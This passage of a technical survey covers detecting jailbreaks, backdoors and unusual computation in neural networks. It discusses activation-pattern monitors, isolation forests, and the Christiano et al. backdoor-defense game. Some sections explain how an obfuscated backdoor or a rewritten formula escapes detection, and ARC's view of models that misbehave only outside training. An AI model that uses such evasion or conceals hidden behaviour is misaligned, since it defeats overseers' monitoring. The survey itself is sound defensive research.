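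*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses one number per layer to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model to do something it was trained to refuse. The method compares each new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 openly harmful reference prompts, none of them jailbreaks. At each layer, it ranks the references by how close their last-token activations are to the new prompt's, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless references. Low numbers in every layer mean that the prompt stays close to harmless ones, whereas a jailbreak typically looks harmful in some layers and harmless in others.

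The forest has 500 trees, grown only on the resulting lists of numbers from harmless prompts. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so each list has 32 entries. If 10 entries are unusual, eight random splits will include at least one of those 10 about 95% of the time. AUROC, averaged over ten kinds of jailbreak, was between 0.92 and 0.95 on each of four language models.

This experiment also provides the best evidence that the forest itself can help. On three kinds of jailbreak, Zhang and colleagues compared it with two other detectors that used the same numbers. The forest's average AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.88 for a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data, and 0.81 for PCA. They did not test a forest grown on the raw activations or a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance.

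The results depended on the reference prompts. When all the harmless references came from one dataset and all the harmful ones from another, AUROC averaged 0.88 across the combinations tested. Doubling the number of references slightly lowered AUROC.

The detector performed much worse when false alarms had to be very rare. For one kind of jailbreak, it caught 93% with false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts, 74% at 1%, and 19% at 0.1%. The two other detectors in the comparison caught even fewer at 0.1%.

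Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption*, came closer to the literal method, but with time series instead of text. They fed language models measurements from computer servers, a pump and two water systems, with one token per time step. They joined the output vectors for all the time steps into one long vector, shortened it with PCA, and grew an isolation forest on the result. Detection was offline, since they grew the forest on the unlabeled test data.

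The forest did better on these features than on the original measurements, but still did not do well. On one of the water systems, its average AUROC was below 0.5 with every model. When the researchers fed in the measurements without rounding them to the nearest word, a version of the language model Qwen2 with 0.5 billion weights beat two versions with 7 billion by 7 to 8 percentage points of AUROC. Dilution might partly explain this gap, since the larger models produce four times as many coordinates per time step, but the models also differ in other ways.

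Hermary and colleagues then replaced the trained weights with random ones. The table gives the average AUROC over all four datasets and all lengths of time they tried.

| Language model | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion weights) | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Phi-3 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Training on language hardly helped, and usually made the features slightly worse for this purpose. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) reports something similar with networks built for the data in question, so a language model's lack of preparation for readings from a pump may not fully explain the result. The detector in *RangeAD* uses no random splits. It records the normal range of every neuron it monitors and counts how many fall outside their ranges on a new input. On 12 tabular datasets, training the network improved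 the detector, but even with an untrained network it had a higher average AUROC than almost all of the 18 other methods tested, one of which was an isolation forest.

An untrained network has no learned mechanisms, normal or abnormal. A detector that works about as well on an untrained network as on a trained one is probably responding to unusual inputs, and its score is weak evidence of whether a trained model reached its output in an unusual way.

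## What a rare route means inside the model itself

In an ordinary feed-forward network, every input passes through the same layers in the same order, and each layer does the same arithmetic on every input. A photograph of an airplane and one of a frog with a checkerboard on it both pass through every layer, so the "short path" of an isolation forest has no direct counterpart in the network.

An input's route through a model can mean which neurons it activates and, as a result, which weights affect the output. In a mixture-of-experts model, the route can also mean which experts process each token. The experts are subnetworks, and a small component called a router sends each token to a few of the many available. Some designs also vary the number of steps, for example by stopping early when an answer already looks certain. The route then has a literal length, but short routes are meant for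 easy inputs, not strange ones.

### Four routes through two neurons

Routes are easiest to see in a network of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If the result is positive, the neuron is on and passes it forward. Otherwise the neuron is off and outputs zero. Take a network with inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, two hidden neurons and one output *y*:

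*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*y* = 2*h*₁ + 3*h*₂

A neuron that is off adds nothing to the output, so we can delete it from the formula. What remains is a linear function, and there is one for each of the four on-off patterns:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 |
| On | Off | 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 2 |
| Off | On | 3*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ |
| On | On | 5*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 2 |

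The same holds for ReLU networks of any size. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) define an activation pattern as the list of which neurons are on and off. Inputs that share a pattern form an activation region, where the network applies a single linear function.

The inputs (0.5, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.3) both produce an output of 0.6, the first through the first neuron and the second through the second neuron. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) use the term "active path" for a chain of weights that connects an input feature to the output without passing through a neuron that is off. They also measure each feature's contribution by multiplying its value by its slope in the linear function that applies to that input. *x*₂ contributes +1.6 to the output in the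 first case and −0.9 in the second, a difference that can't be seen from the outputs alone.

We can redraw this network as a decision tree that tests the first neuron, then the second, and then applies one of the four formulas. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) describes this equivalence for several kinds of network, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves that every feed-forward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree. In the construction in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023), a network with *n* neurons becomes a tree of depth *n*, and each path from the root to a leaf is one activation pattern, so all paths are equally long. Skipping tests whose results are already settled would shorten some paths, but their lengths would then depend on the order in which the tree tests the neurons.

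Paths of equal length can differ in how many inputs take them. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1, each of the four patterns occurs a quarter of the time. Changing the 1 in the first neuron's formula to 1.8 makes that neuron switch on for only 2% of inputs, and the two patterns in which it is on then occur 1% of the time each. Every path still has two tests, so finding the rare ones requires counting the inputs that take each path.

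### Too many patterns to count

Counting exact patterns works with two neurons but soon becomes impractical as neurons are added. Forty neurons allow 2⁴⁰ patterns, or about 1.1 trillion, and a trusted set of a million inputs can cover fewer than one in a million of them. An otherwise ordinary new input may well have a pattern that no trusted input had.

Not every pattern can occur. For a single hidden layer of *m* neurons with randomly chosen weights and *n* inputs, Hanin and Rolnick give the number of regions as the sum of the binomial coefficients C(*m*, 0) + C(*m*, 1) + … + C(*m*, *n*). With 40 neurons and 2 inputs, the sum is only 821. With 10 inputs it is about 1.2 billion, and with 40 or more inputs all 1.1 trillion patterns can occur. Even a small 28 by 28 pixel image has 784 inputs.

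Hanin and Rolnick proved that, under mild conditions on the weights, the average number of regions in a given volume of input space grows at most like the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, however many layers the network has. They also trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons to recognize handwritten digits. A straight line in input space through one of the digit images crossed about 96 regions, roughly one per neuron. Training the networks to memorize random labels raised the count only slightly.

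Even if real data are simple, they may use many of the available activation patterns. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) reports an experiment in which every input was generated from two random numbers and passed to a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons. On average, 2,000 test inputs produced 1,988 different patterns, so at least 1,976 of the inputs had a pattern that no other input shared. A standard statistical estimate of the chance that the next input has a new pattern is the share of inputs so far whose pattern occurred only once. Here that share is almost 99%, so a detector that flagged every unseen pattern would flag nearly everything.

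This undermines an argument that Mark Xu made to Filan in favor of flagging anything new. If an internal check never failed on a million trusted inputs, and new inputs come from the same source, the check probably fails no more than about once in a million inputs, so raising an alarm on its first failure should cause few false alarms. The argument is sound for one check, but with *K* possible mechanisms and *N* trusted inputs, the expected chance that a normal input uses a mechanism not yet seen is at most about 0.37*K*/*N*. This bound is below 0.04% for a thousand mechanisms and a million trusted inputs, but with a trillion patterns instead of a thousand mechanisms, it exceeds 100% and is useless.

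The frequencies of activation patterns are also hard to estimate. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) calls estimating their joint probabilities from samples intractable when there are many hidden neurons. A new pattern also may not mean a new computation. If every neuron in a later layer is off, for example, the earlier neurons can switch on and off without changing the linear function from input to output.

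A practical monitor therefore has to group similar patterns or track only some of the neurons. In one setting, though, exact routes are few enough for rarity to come with a mathematical guarantee.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, modeled backdoor detection as a game. The two players first agree on a class of functions that take *n* bits and return 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The game then goes as follows:

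1. The attacker chooses an original function *f* from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. A trigger *x\** is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\** from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives *f* with a fresh random input or *f\** with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

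The defender could win half the time by guessing, but can also read the function's complete description and run the function on more random inputs. The attacker knows the defender's strategy in advance. If some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, the class is called "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ".

Defense is possible because the trigger is random. An attacker free to choose the trigger could take any two functions that differ on a single input, call one the original and the other the backdoored version, and use that input as the trigger. Nothing would then show which one was backdoored.

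The order of the steps also matters. Suppose each function in the class returns 1 on exactly one input, and the attacker sees the trigger before choosing *f*. The attacker can pick the *f* that returns 1 only on the trigger and an *f\** that returns 1 only on some other random input, which removes a backdoor instead of inserting one. Whether given *f* or *f\**, the defender sees a function that returns 1 on a single input, along with an input that is almost certainly not that one, so no strategy can do better than guessing.

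### Defending by relearning the function

Without limits on computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, a class might contain the functions on a line that return 1 for everything to the right of some threshold and 0 for the rest. These functions can give a single point either label, but with two points they can never label the left one 1 and the right one 0, so the class has a VC dimension of 1. A class with a higher VC dimension is more flexible, and learning one of its functions takes more examples.

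For a class of VC dimension *d*, the main theorem states that the best achievable confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The confidence approaches 1 exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/*d*. The proof gives explicit limits. Some strategy always wins with probability at least 1 − 15*d*ε, and no strategy can guarantee more than 1 − (*d* − 1)ε/2, except that guessing always secures ½. If *d* is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in 100,000, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time.

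To do this, the defender runs the suspect function on a random sample of inputs and uses the results to predict its output on the input in question. The sample has fewer than about 1/(5ε) inputs, so there is at least an 80% chance that *f* and *f\** agree on all of them. When they do, the defender is predicting the original function's output, even if the suspect function is the backdoored one. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the result differs from the suspect function's output. The proof relies on an older theorem by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, which guarantees a prediction method that is wrong at most *d*/*m* of the time after seeing *m* − 1 examples.

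According to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights. In a network with a billion weights, a backdoor would therefore have to affect far fewer than one input in a billion. ARC considers this assumption reasonable for a model that misbehaves only outside training, because training would expose and remove more frequent misbehavior. But relearning, such as further training on trusted data, looks less promising for such a model than for one with a planted backdoor.

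An appendix replaces relearning with a single random draw. The defender picks a function *h* from the class with probability proportional to *P*(*h*)e^(−*m*·distance), where *P* is a starting distribution over the class and the distance is the share of inputs on which *h* and the suspect function disagree. The defender then raises the alarm if *h* disagrees with the suspect function on the given input. Christiano and colleagues proved three theorems about this method:

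- If the original function is itself a random draw from *P*, the defender wins with probability at least 1 − O(*d*ε log(1/(*d*ε))), for any ε up to 1/(2*d*).
- Two specially constructed choices of *P* give the same guarantee whichever original function the attacker picks.
- For every *d* and every *m* ≥ 2*d*, there is a class in which the drawn function has an error of at least order (*d*/*m*) log(*m*/*d*). This happens for at least one original function under any *P*, and on average under some *P*. This way of proving the guarantee therefore can't get rid of the logarithm.

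The voting strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a defender can reach any confidence 1 − δ in time polynomial in *n* and 1/δ, provided ε is below some polynomially small limit. They proved that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. By the standard definition, a class is efficiently learnable if a fast algorithm can probably find an approximately correct function from a polynomial number of random examples.

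The reverse is false, at least when programs can consult a shared table of random bits (the "random oracle" model). With overwhelming probability over the table, there is a class of 2ⁿ random functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Any two functions in the class differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no close substitute for the original, and the defender wins by never raising the alarm. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a similar class exists without the table, if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert).

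### The leaf that gives a backdoor away

None of these strategies looks at how the function computed its answer. The defense for decision trees does, and it needs nothing else.

In this setting, a decision tree tests one input bit at each node, goes left or right depending on the result, and returns the 0 or 1 at the leaf it reaches. The theorem states that the class of trees with at most *s* leaves, where *s* is polynomial in *n*, is efficiently defendable when inputs are uniformly random bits. The defender draws no examples and takes about as long as running the tree once. It follows the given input to its leaf, counts the distinct bits tested on the way, and flags the input if the count is too high.

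Each test of a new bit halves the share of inputs still on the path, so a leaf at depth *d* receives a share 2^(−*d*) of all inputs. The defender rejects the input if 2^(−*d*) ≤ δ/*s*, and the guarantee holds when ε is below δ²/*s*². With 1,000 leaves and δ at 5%, the defender rejects any input that reaches depth 15 or more, and the guarantee holds if the attacker changes the output on fewer than 2.5 inputs in a billion.

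False alarms are rare because a tree of this size can't send many inputs to deep leaves. A leaf at depth 15 receives one input in 32,768, and even if all 1,000 leaves were that deep or deeper, together they would receive only about 3% of inputs. (Such a tree is impossible, since every input has to end up somewhere, but the bound is enough for the proof.)

To see why the trigger ends up deep, suppose it reaches depth *a* in the original tree and depth *b* in the backdoored one. Reaching both leaves fixes at most *a* + *b* bits, so at least a share 2^(−(*a*+*b*)) of all inputs reach the same two leaves as the trigger. Each tree gives one answer per leaf, and the two trees disagree on the trigger, so they disagree on all of these inputs too. That share can't exceed ε, so in this example *a* + *b* is at least 29. Since the trigger is random, it probably reached a depth of 14 or less in the original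 tree. Its depth in the backdoored tree is then at least 15, and the defender catches it.

The backdoored tree has to check many bits to change the answer on the trigger and almost nowhere else. Those extra checks make the path long and therefore rare. The attacker can't avoid this by making the whole tree deep, because the size limit caps the number of leaves.

### Long paths in one tree, short paths in the other

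An isolation forest gives shorter paths higher anomaly scores, but in the model's own tree the long paths are the rare ones, so copying the forest's formula would reverse the ranking. With subsamples of 256, a depth of 3 scores 0.82 and a depth of 15 scores 0.36. In a decision tree like the one above, the formula would mark a leaf that receives one input in eight as highly anomalous and the backdoor's leaf as normal.

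The reason is that the two kinds of tree are built differently. In an isolation tree, every leaf holds about the same number of points, and a shallower leaf indicates more empty space around its point. In the model's tree, the tests are fixed before any input arrives and random bits fill the whole space evenly, so a path with more tests covers a smaller region and receives fewer inputs. An anomaly has few neighbors in either tree, but its path is short in an isolation tree and long in the model's tree.

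The share of normal inputs that take the same route is a measure of rarity that carries over from decision trees to other models. When the input bits are uniformly random, a path's depth gives this share directly. Depth is less reliable for real inputs, whose bits can be correlated. If two bits always agree, testing the second after the first removes no inputs, so a path with many tests can still be common. The proof for decision trees assumes independent bits, but Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar fast defenses exist for other functions that are constant over whole regions, perhaps even with other input distributions.

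When a leaf's depth doesn't indicate how rarely inputs reach it, the defender has to count how many trusted inputs reach each leaf. Christiano's 2022 proposal applies the same rule to reasons instead of leaves. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one trusted input at a leaf that receives one input in 20,000, the defender needs about 60,000 trusted inputs.

All paths in a ReLU network are equally long, so the only way left to find rare ones is to count how many inputs reach each leaf. The obstacle is the number of leaves, *s*. The decision-tree defense keeps false alarms below δ by rejecting only leaves that receive at most a δ/*s* share of inputs. If *s* is 1.1 trillion and δ is 5%, that share is one in 22 trillion, too small to measure with any trusted set.

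### Backdoors without a rare step

A defender could try to avoid huge numbers of routes by checking each small step of the computation separately. In a Boolean formula, which combines input bits using AND and OR gates, this means checking whether any gate receives a combination of values that is rare on random inputs. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that this check misses. The original formula is *x*ₙ AND *x*ₙ₋₁. The backdoored one disagrees with it only on the input in which every bit is 1 except the last, but its gates are nested so that each receives every possible combination of values on at least an eighth of all inputs.

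The same backdoored function can also be written as (*x*₁ AND *x*₂ AND … AND *x*ₙ₋₁) OR (*x*ₙ AND *x*ₙ₋₁). The first bracket is true for only two of the 2ⁿ inputs. With 40 bits, that is about one input in 550 billion, so the backdoor is obvious. Whether a route looks rare can therefore depend on how someone wrote the function. Recording the values at all the gates together doesn't help find the backdoor in Read's version. Those values include every input bit, so each input has a unique record and all the records are equally rare.

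Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting a formula before looking for rare events in it. They leave open whether any efficient defense exists for polynomial-size formulas. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, such formulas cannot be learned efficiently, so relearning them would not be an efficient defense.

They also proved that, under two cryptographic assumptions, the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable, so rewriting can't work in every case. A Boolean circuit is like a formula except that it can reuse intermediate results, and circuits are about as expressive as neural networks. The assumptions are that one-way functions exist and that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This kind of obfuscation scrambles a circuit without changing what it computes, so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits of the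 same size it came from.

The attacker starts with a circuit that uses a secret key to compute outputs that look random, and obfuscates it. After seeing the trigger, the attacker "punctures" the key at that input. The punctured key gives the right output everywhere else but reveals nothing about the output on the trigger. The attacker then writes the opposite of the correct output into the circuit for that input, and obfuscates the result. The two obfuscated circuits differ on one of 2ⁿ inputs, but no polynomial-time defender can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. The backdoored circuit contains a branch that only the trigger uses, but the obfuscation hides it.

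This is a worst case, and ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. They are more concerned that trained networks may be obfuscated in a looser sense, since people already find them very hard to read. They also note that a defender with the original key could easily detect the trigger. By analogy, a record of how a model was trained might help a defender even when the finished weights don't.

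In the theorem, the attacker can also write the function directly. Many real attackers can only add mislabeled examples to the training data, and Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that they can't achieve this kind of secrecy. If training on labeled examples makes a model respond to the right triggers, the training procedure has learned the rule that defines those triggers. A defender with as many labeled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. An attacker also can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn.

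Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 and two secret rules. Under the simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models separated new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders trained on the same number of examples reached 85% to 93%. The harder rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added them up and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The models memorized much of their training data, but on new lists both attacker and defender stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

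Kaneko's result removes the cryptographic obstacle for one common kind of backdoor, but it applies to a defender who has labeled examples of triggers. A defender with only a trusted set must decide which differences between routes to count from normal inputs alone.

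## Checking activation patterns against those seen in training

A simple way to compare computational paths is to record which neurons in one layer are active and check that pattern against those produced by normal inputs. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes such a monitor for the image classifiers in self-driving cars. In the paper's example, a network classifies a scooter as a car, but no car in its training data produced the same activation pattern, so the monitor warns that the decision may be unreliable.

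A classifier's confidence is a poor substitute for such a check. In their tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained a classifier on handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It labeled about 4,000 of them as digits, each with a probability of at least 0.95.

### Building the monitor

The monitor watches one layer of ReLU neurons close to the output, where neurons tend to respond to high-level features. After the network's training is over, its developers take these steps:

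1. Run the training images through the network again and keep those that it classifies correctly.
2. For each of these images, write 1 for every neuron in the layer that is on and 0 for every neuron that is off.
3. Add this activation pattern to the stored set for the image's class.
4. Widen each set by adding every pattern within a Hamming distance of γ from a stored one. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions in which they differ.

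When a new image arrives, the network classifies it, and the monitor looks for its pattern in the set for the predicted class. If the pattern isn't there, the monitor gives a warning.

Suppose the layer has three neurons and every car in the training data produces the pattern 001, with only the third neuron on. With γ at 0, the set for cars contains only 001. With γ at 1, it also contains 101, 011 and 000. With γ at 2, it contains every pattern except 110. With γ at 3, it contains all eight patterns, so the monitor never warns about anything the network classifies as a car. A scooter with the pattern 011 would cause a warning only with γ at 0.

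Larger layers have far too many patterns to list, so the monitor stores each set as a binary decision diagram. This is a decision tree whose leaves are "stored" and "not stored", with identical branches merged and unnecessary tests left out. This form makes the set easy to widen. Dropping the test of the first bit turns 001 into −01, which covers both 001 and 101. Doing this for each bit separately and combining the results gives the set for γ = 1.

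Looking up a pattern takes at most one test per neuron, but the diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues suggest monitoring only the neurons that most affect the score of the class in question. In the last layer before the output, these are usually the neurons with the largest weights, positive or negative, leading to that class.

### The trade-off between fine and coarse patterns

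The monitor flags almost every new image as unfamiliar if the set of accepted patterns is too small, and flags none if the set is too large. Cheng and colleagues measured this trade-off on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by monitoring a 40-neuron layer of a network that misclassified 1.19% of new images. The last column of the table is derived from the other figures.

| γ | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that were misclassified | Share of all errors caught |
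|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% |

The network misclassifies 119 of 10,000 images. With γ at 0, the monitor flags 766 images, including 82 (69%) of the 119 errors. With γ at 2, it flags only 60 images, including 19 of the errors. A warning is then much more informative, since a flagged image is about 27 times as likely to be misclassified as an average one, but the monitor misses 100 of the 119 errors.

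Surprisingly, 92% of new images had a pattern that was already in the set, even though the 60,000 training images can have produced at most 60,000 of the 1.1 trillion patterns possible with 40 neurons. But in the experiment by Kutluozen and colleagues with 1,024 neurons, almost every input had its own pattern. A small layer near the output probably makes matches more likely, because training pushes images of the same class toward similar activations there.

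The second test used German traffic signs. The monitor covered only stop signs and tracked 21 of the layer's 84 neurons. Raising γ from 0 to 3 reduced the share of images flagged from 32.92% to 4.58% and increased the share of flagged images that were misclassified from 10.13% to 54.54%. The network's overall error rate of 3.27% covers all 43 kinds of sign, so we can't use it to calculate what share of the errors on stop signs the monitor caught.

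We can still compare the settings with each other. On traffic signs, raising γ from 0 to 3 cut the number of errors the monitor flagged by about a quarter. On digits, raising γ from 0 to 2 cut it by more than three quarters. The traffic-sign test was probably very small, though, since its percentages fit a sample of 240 images, with eight flagged errors at γ = 0 and six at γ = 3.

Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing γ by raising it step by step on labeled validation images until most warnings coincide with misclassifications. This suits a monitor meant to catch ordinary errors, but misclassifications are a poor guide when an unusual mechanism can give the right answer, as with the checkerboard on a picture of an airplane. The developers could instead choose γ to give an acceptable rate of false alarms on trusted inputs.

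### Whether a pattern occurred, but not how often

The stored set doesn't record how often each pattern occurred in training. If 5,000 training images produce one pattern and a single odd image produces another, the monitor treats both as equally normal. Widening the set makes this worse, because with 40 neurons and γ at 2, the odd image's pattern also adds 820 neighboring patterns. The monitor therefore measures rarity only crudely, by separating patterns near a training pattern from the rest.

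Suppose an attacker adds the checkerboard to 120 of 60,000 training images and labels them all "airplane". After training, the network classifies these images as airplanes, so the monitor counts them as correctly classified and stores their patterns. When the trigger appears later, its pattern will probably already be in the stored set. Christiano's rarity rule could still flag the checkerboard as a rare reason for a classification, but the monitor can't apply that rule because it doesn't record how often each pattern occurred.

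To fix this, the detector would have to count groups of similar patterns instead of exact patterns. A detector that flags exact patterns below some minimum count also flags those with a count of zero, so on the digits it would flag at least 7.66% of new images. A clean trusted set would avoid the attack.

Cheng and colleagues stress that a warning from their monitor always means that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class had a pattern within γ of the new one. This certainty may help engineers who need to certify a car's safety, but a warning doesn't guarantee that the network's decision is wrong. Even with γ at 2, the network had correctly classified about two thirds of the flagged digits.

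### Fewer false alarms

A neuron whose value is close to zero can switch on or off after a tiny change in the image. On a laboratory race track, small changes in the light caused too many false alarms for practical use. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) solved this by calculating, for each training image, how much each monitored neuron's value could change if the input changed by up to a chosen amount. If a neuron could end up either on or off, the monitor accepts both.

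Suppose a training image gives three neurons the values −2, −0.1 and 3 before the ReLU, and the permitted changes can move each value by up to 0.5. Only the second neuron can switch, so the monitor stores 001 and 011. Widening by a Hamming distance of 1 would also add 101 and 000, although each requires switching a neuron whose value is far from zero.

The resulting monitor provably never warns about an input within the permitted distance of a training input. In a preliminary test on the track, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of images. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. However, Cheng also found monitors that gave no false alarms but hardly ever warned at all.

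The same work allows two bits per neuron to record which of four ranges its value falls in. This makes the patterns finer, but the Hamming distance no longer measures how similar two values are. For example, the two middle ranges have the codes 01 and 10, which differ in both bits even though the ranges are next to each other. The codes 00 and 10 differ in only one bit, but their ranges are two steps apart.

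### From yes or no to a score

Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, dropped the decision diagrams, which they considered too slow for modern networks. Their detector stores every training pattern in a table and scores a new image by its Hamming distance to the nearest one. It also covers convolutional layers, which apply each small filter across an image to produce a grid of values called a channel. The detector keeps only the largest value in each channel and turns it into a 1 or a 0. That value is often positive, so a threshold of zero would mark too many channels as on. The detector instead uses a percentile chosen separately for each layer.

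Olber and colleagues tested this on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means recognizing inputs unlike the training data. They ran 308 experiments on seven image datasets, always tuning the detector on one unfamiliar dataset and testing it on another. With the VGG-16 network, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.884 for the Mahalanobis distance, and took 8 milliseconds per image instead of 217. With ResNet-50, it practically tied with the best alternative, at 0.857 against 0.856. It did much worse when ResNet-50 was trained on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, with an AUROC of about 0.66, while the best method reached 0.82.

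The distance to the nearest pattern gives a graded score, but it still doesn't reflect how often a pattern occurred in training, since a single odd training image with the same pattern reduces the distance to zero. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for 3D object detection, reports that on-off patterns have also helped monitors find objects that 2D detectors missed.

In *HAct*, Mondal and Sundaramoorthi (2023) replaced on-off patterns with histograms. Their method multiplies each input to a layer by each weight it passes through and counts how many of the products fall into each size range, ignoring their signs. It then compares this histogram with the average one for the predicted class. The histogram records the sizes of the products but not which weights produced them, so two different paths can have identical histograms.

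With ResNet-50 and a threshold that accepted 95% of normal photographs, the method wrongly accepted only 0.03% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 20.7% for the next best method. But when a small network had learned eight kinds of object and the unfamiliar images showed two others, the method achieved an AUROC of only 0.67 using just the network's final layer.

Mondal and Sundaramoorthi also tuned one setting for accuracy on unfamiliar images, which can make a detector look better than it is. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) examined detectors fitted on images from the same unfamiliar dataset as the test images. More elaborate fitting improved the reported results, but not the results on datasets left out of the fitting. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate the results in this way.

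### Results on recent benchmarks

Recent comparisons tend to leave out detectors that give only a yes-or-no result. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 monitors by AUROC but had to omit the box monitor, which is closely related to the pattern monitor, because it has no single threshold to vary. A box monitor records each neuron's lowest and highest values on the training images of a class, and warns if any neuron's value on a new image falls outside its range. None of the 19 monitors did best on every kind of unfamiliar image. The monitor that best detected digits with added noise, with an AUROC of 0.89, scored 0 on digits with inverted colors, meaning it rated practically all of them as more normal than unaltered digits.

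Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, turn the box monitor into a graded score by adding up how far the values fall outside their ranges. They sort the training images of each class into groups and build a separate box for each group. In fully connected networks, they form these groups by the Hamming distance between activation patterns. For the convolutional image classifiers in their main tests, they instead use the share of positions at which each channel is on.

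The table compares one version of this score with the best of 11 other detectors on each task, measured by AUROC. "Distant" images look very different from the training images, while "similar" ones show other classes in much the same style.

| Training images | Distant: box score | Distant: best other | Similar: box score | Similar: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.951 | 0.935 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
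| CIFAR-100 | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.803 | 0.813 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.951 | 0.940 | 0.841 | 0.848 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.951 | 0.965 | 0.779 | 0.814 |

The box score is competitive with the other detectors, and Yahiaoui and colleagues did not tune it on unfamiliar images. But it also uses information beyond which positions are active, such as the lowest and highest value in each channel. When they built the boxes only from the share of active positions, the measure closest to an activation pattern, AUROC rose to 0.958 on distant images for CIFAR-10 but fell to 0.721 on similar images for CIFAR-100. Boxes built from the values in the last layer before the output reached 0.796 on the same CIFAR-100 task. Knowing which parts of the network are active therefore seems to be enough to recognize a very different image, but distinguishing similar images seems to require the actual values.

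Another successor, neuron activation coverage, considers both a neuron's output and its influence on the decision. Liu, Tian and colleagues reported in *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) that it beat 21 earlier methods on three benchmarks. *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) extended it to networks that predict a number instead of a class, where it was the best of three methods in six of ten experiments.

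Distance measures did better on a harder benchmark from 2026. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet labels "electric ray". They tested 21 detectors, including neuron activation coverage, on eight classifiers. The Mahalanobis distance was best on six of the eight, each time in a version from *Mahalanobis++* (2025), which scales every activation vector to the same length before measuring distances. Even the best combination of classifier and detector accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar images when set to accept 95% of normal ones.

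All these benchmarks use unfamiliar images, not familiar ones that the network classifies in an unusual way. An airplane image with the checkerboard on it may produce an ordinary airplane pattern in a late layer, just as it may produce an ordinary activation vector there. To distinguish it from an ordinary airplane image, a monitor would have to record what activated the late neurons.

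## Tracing the route that led to an output

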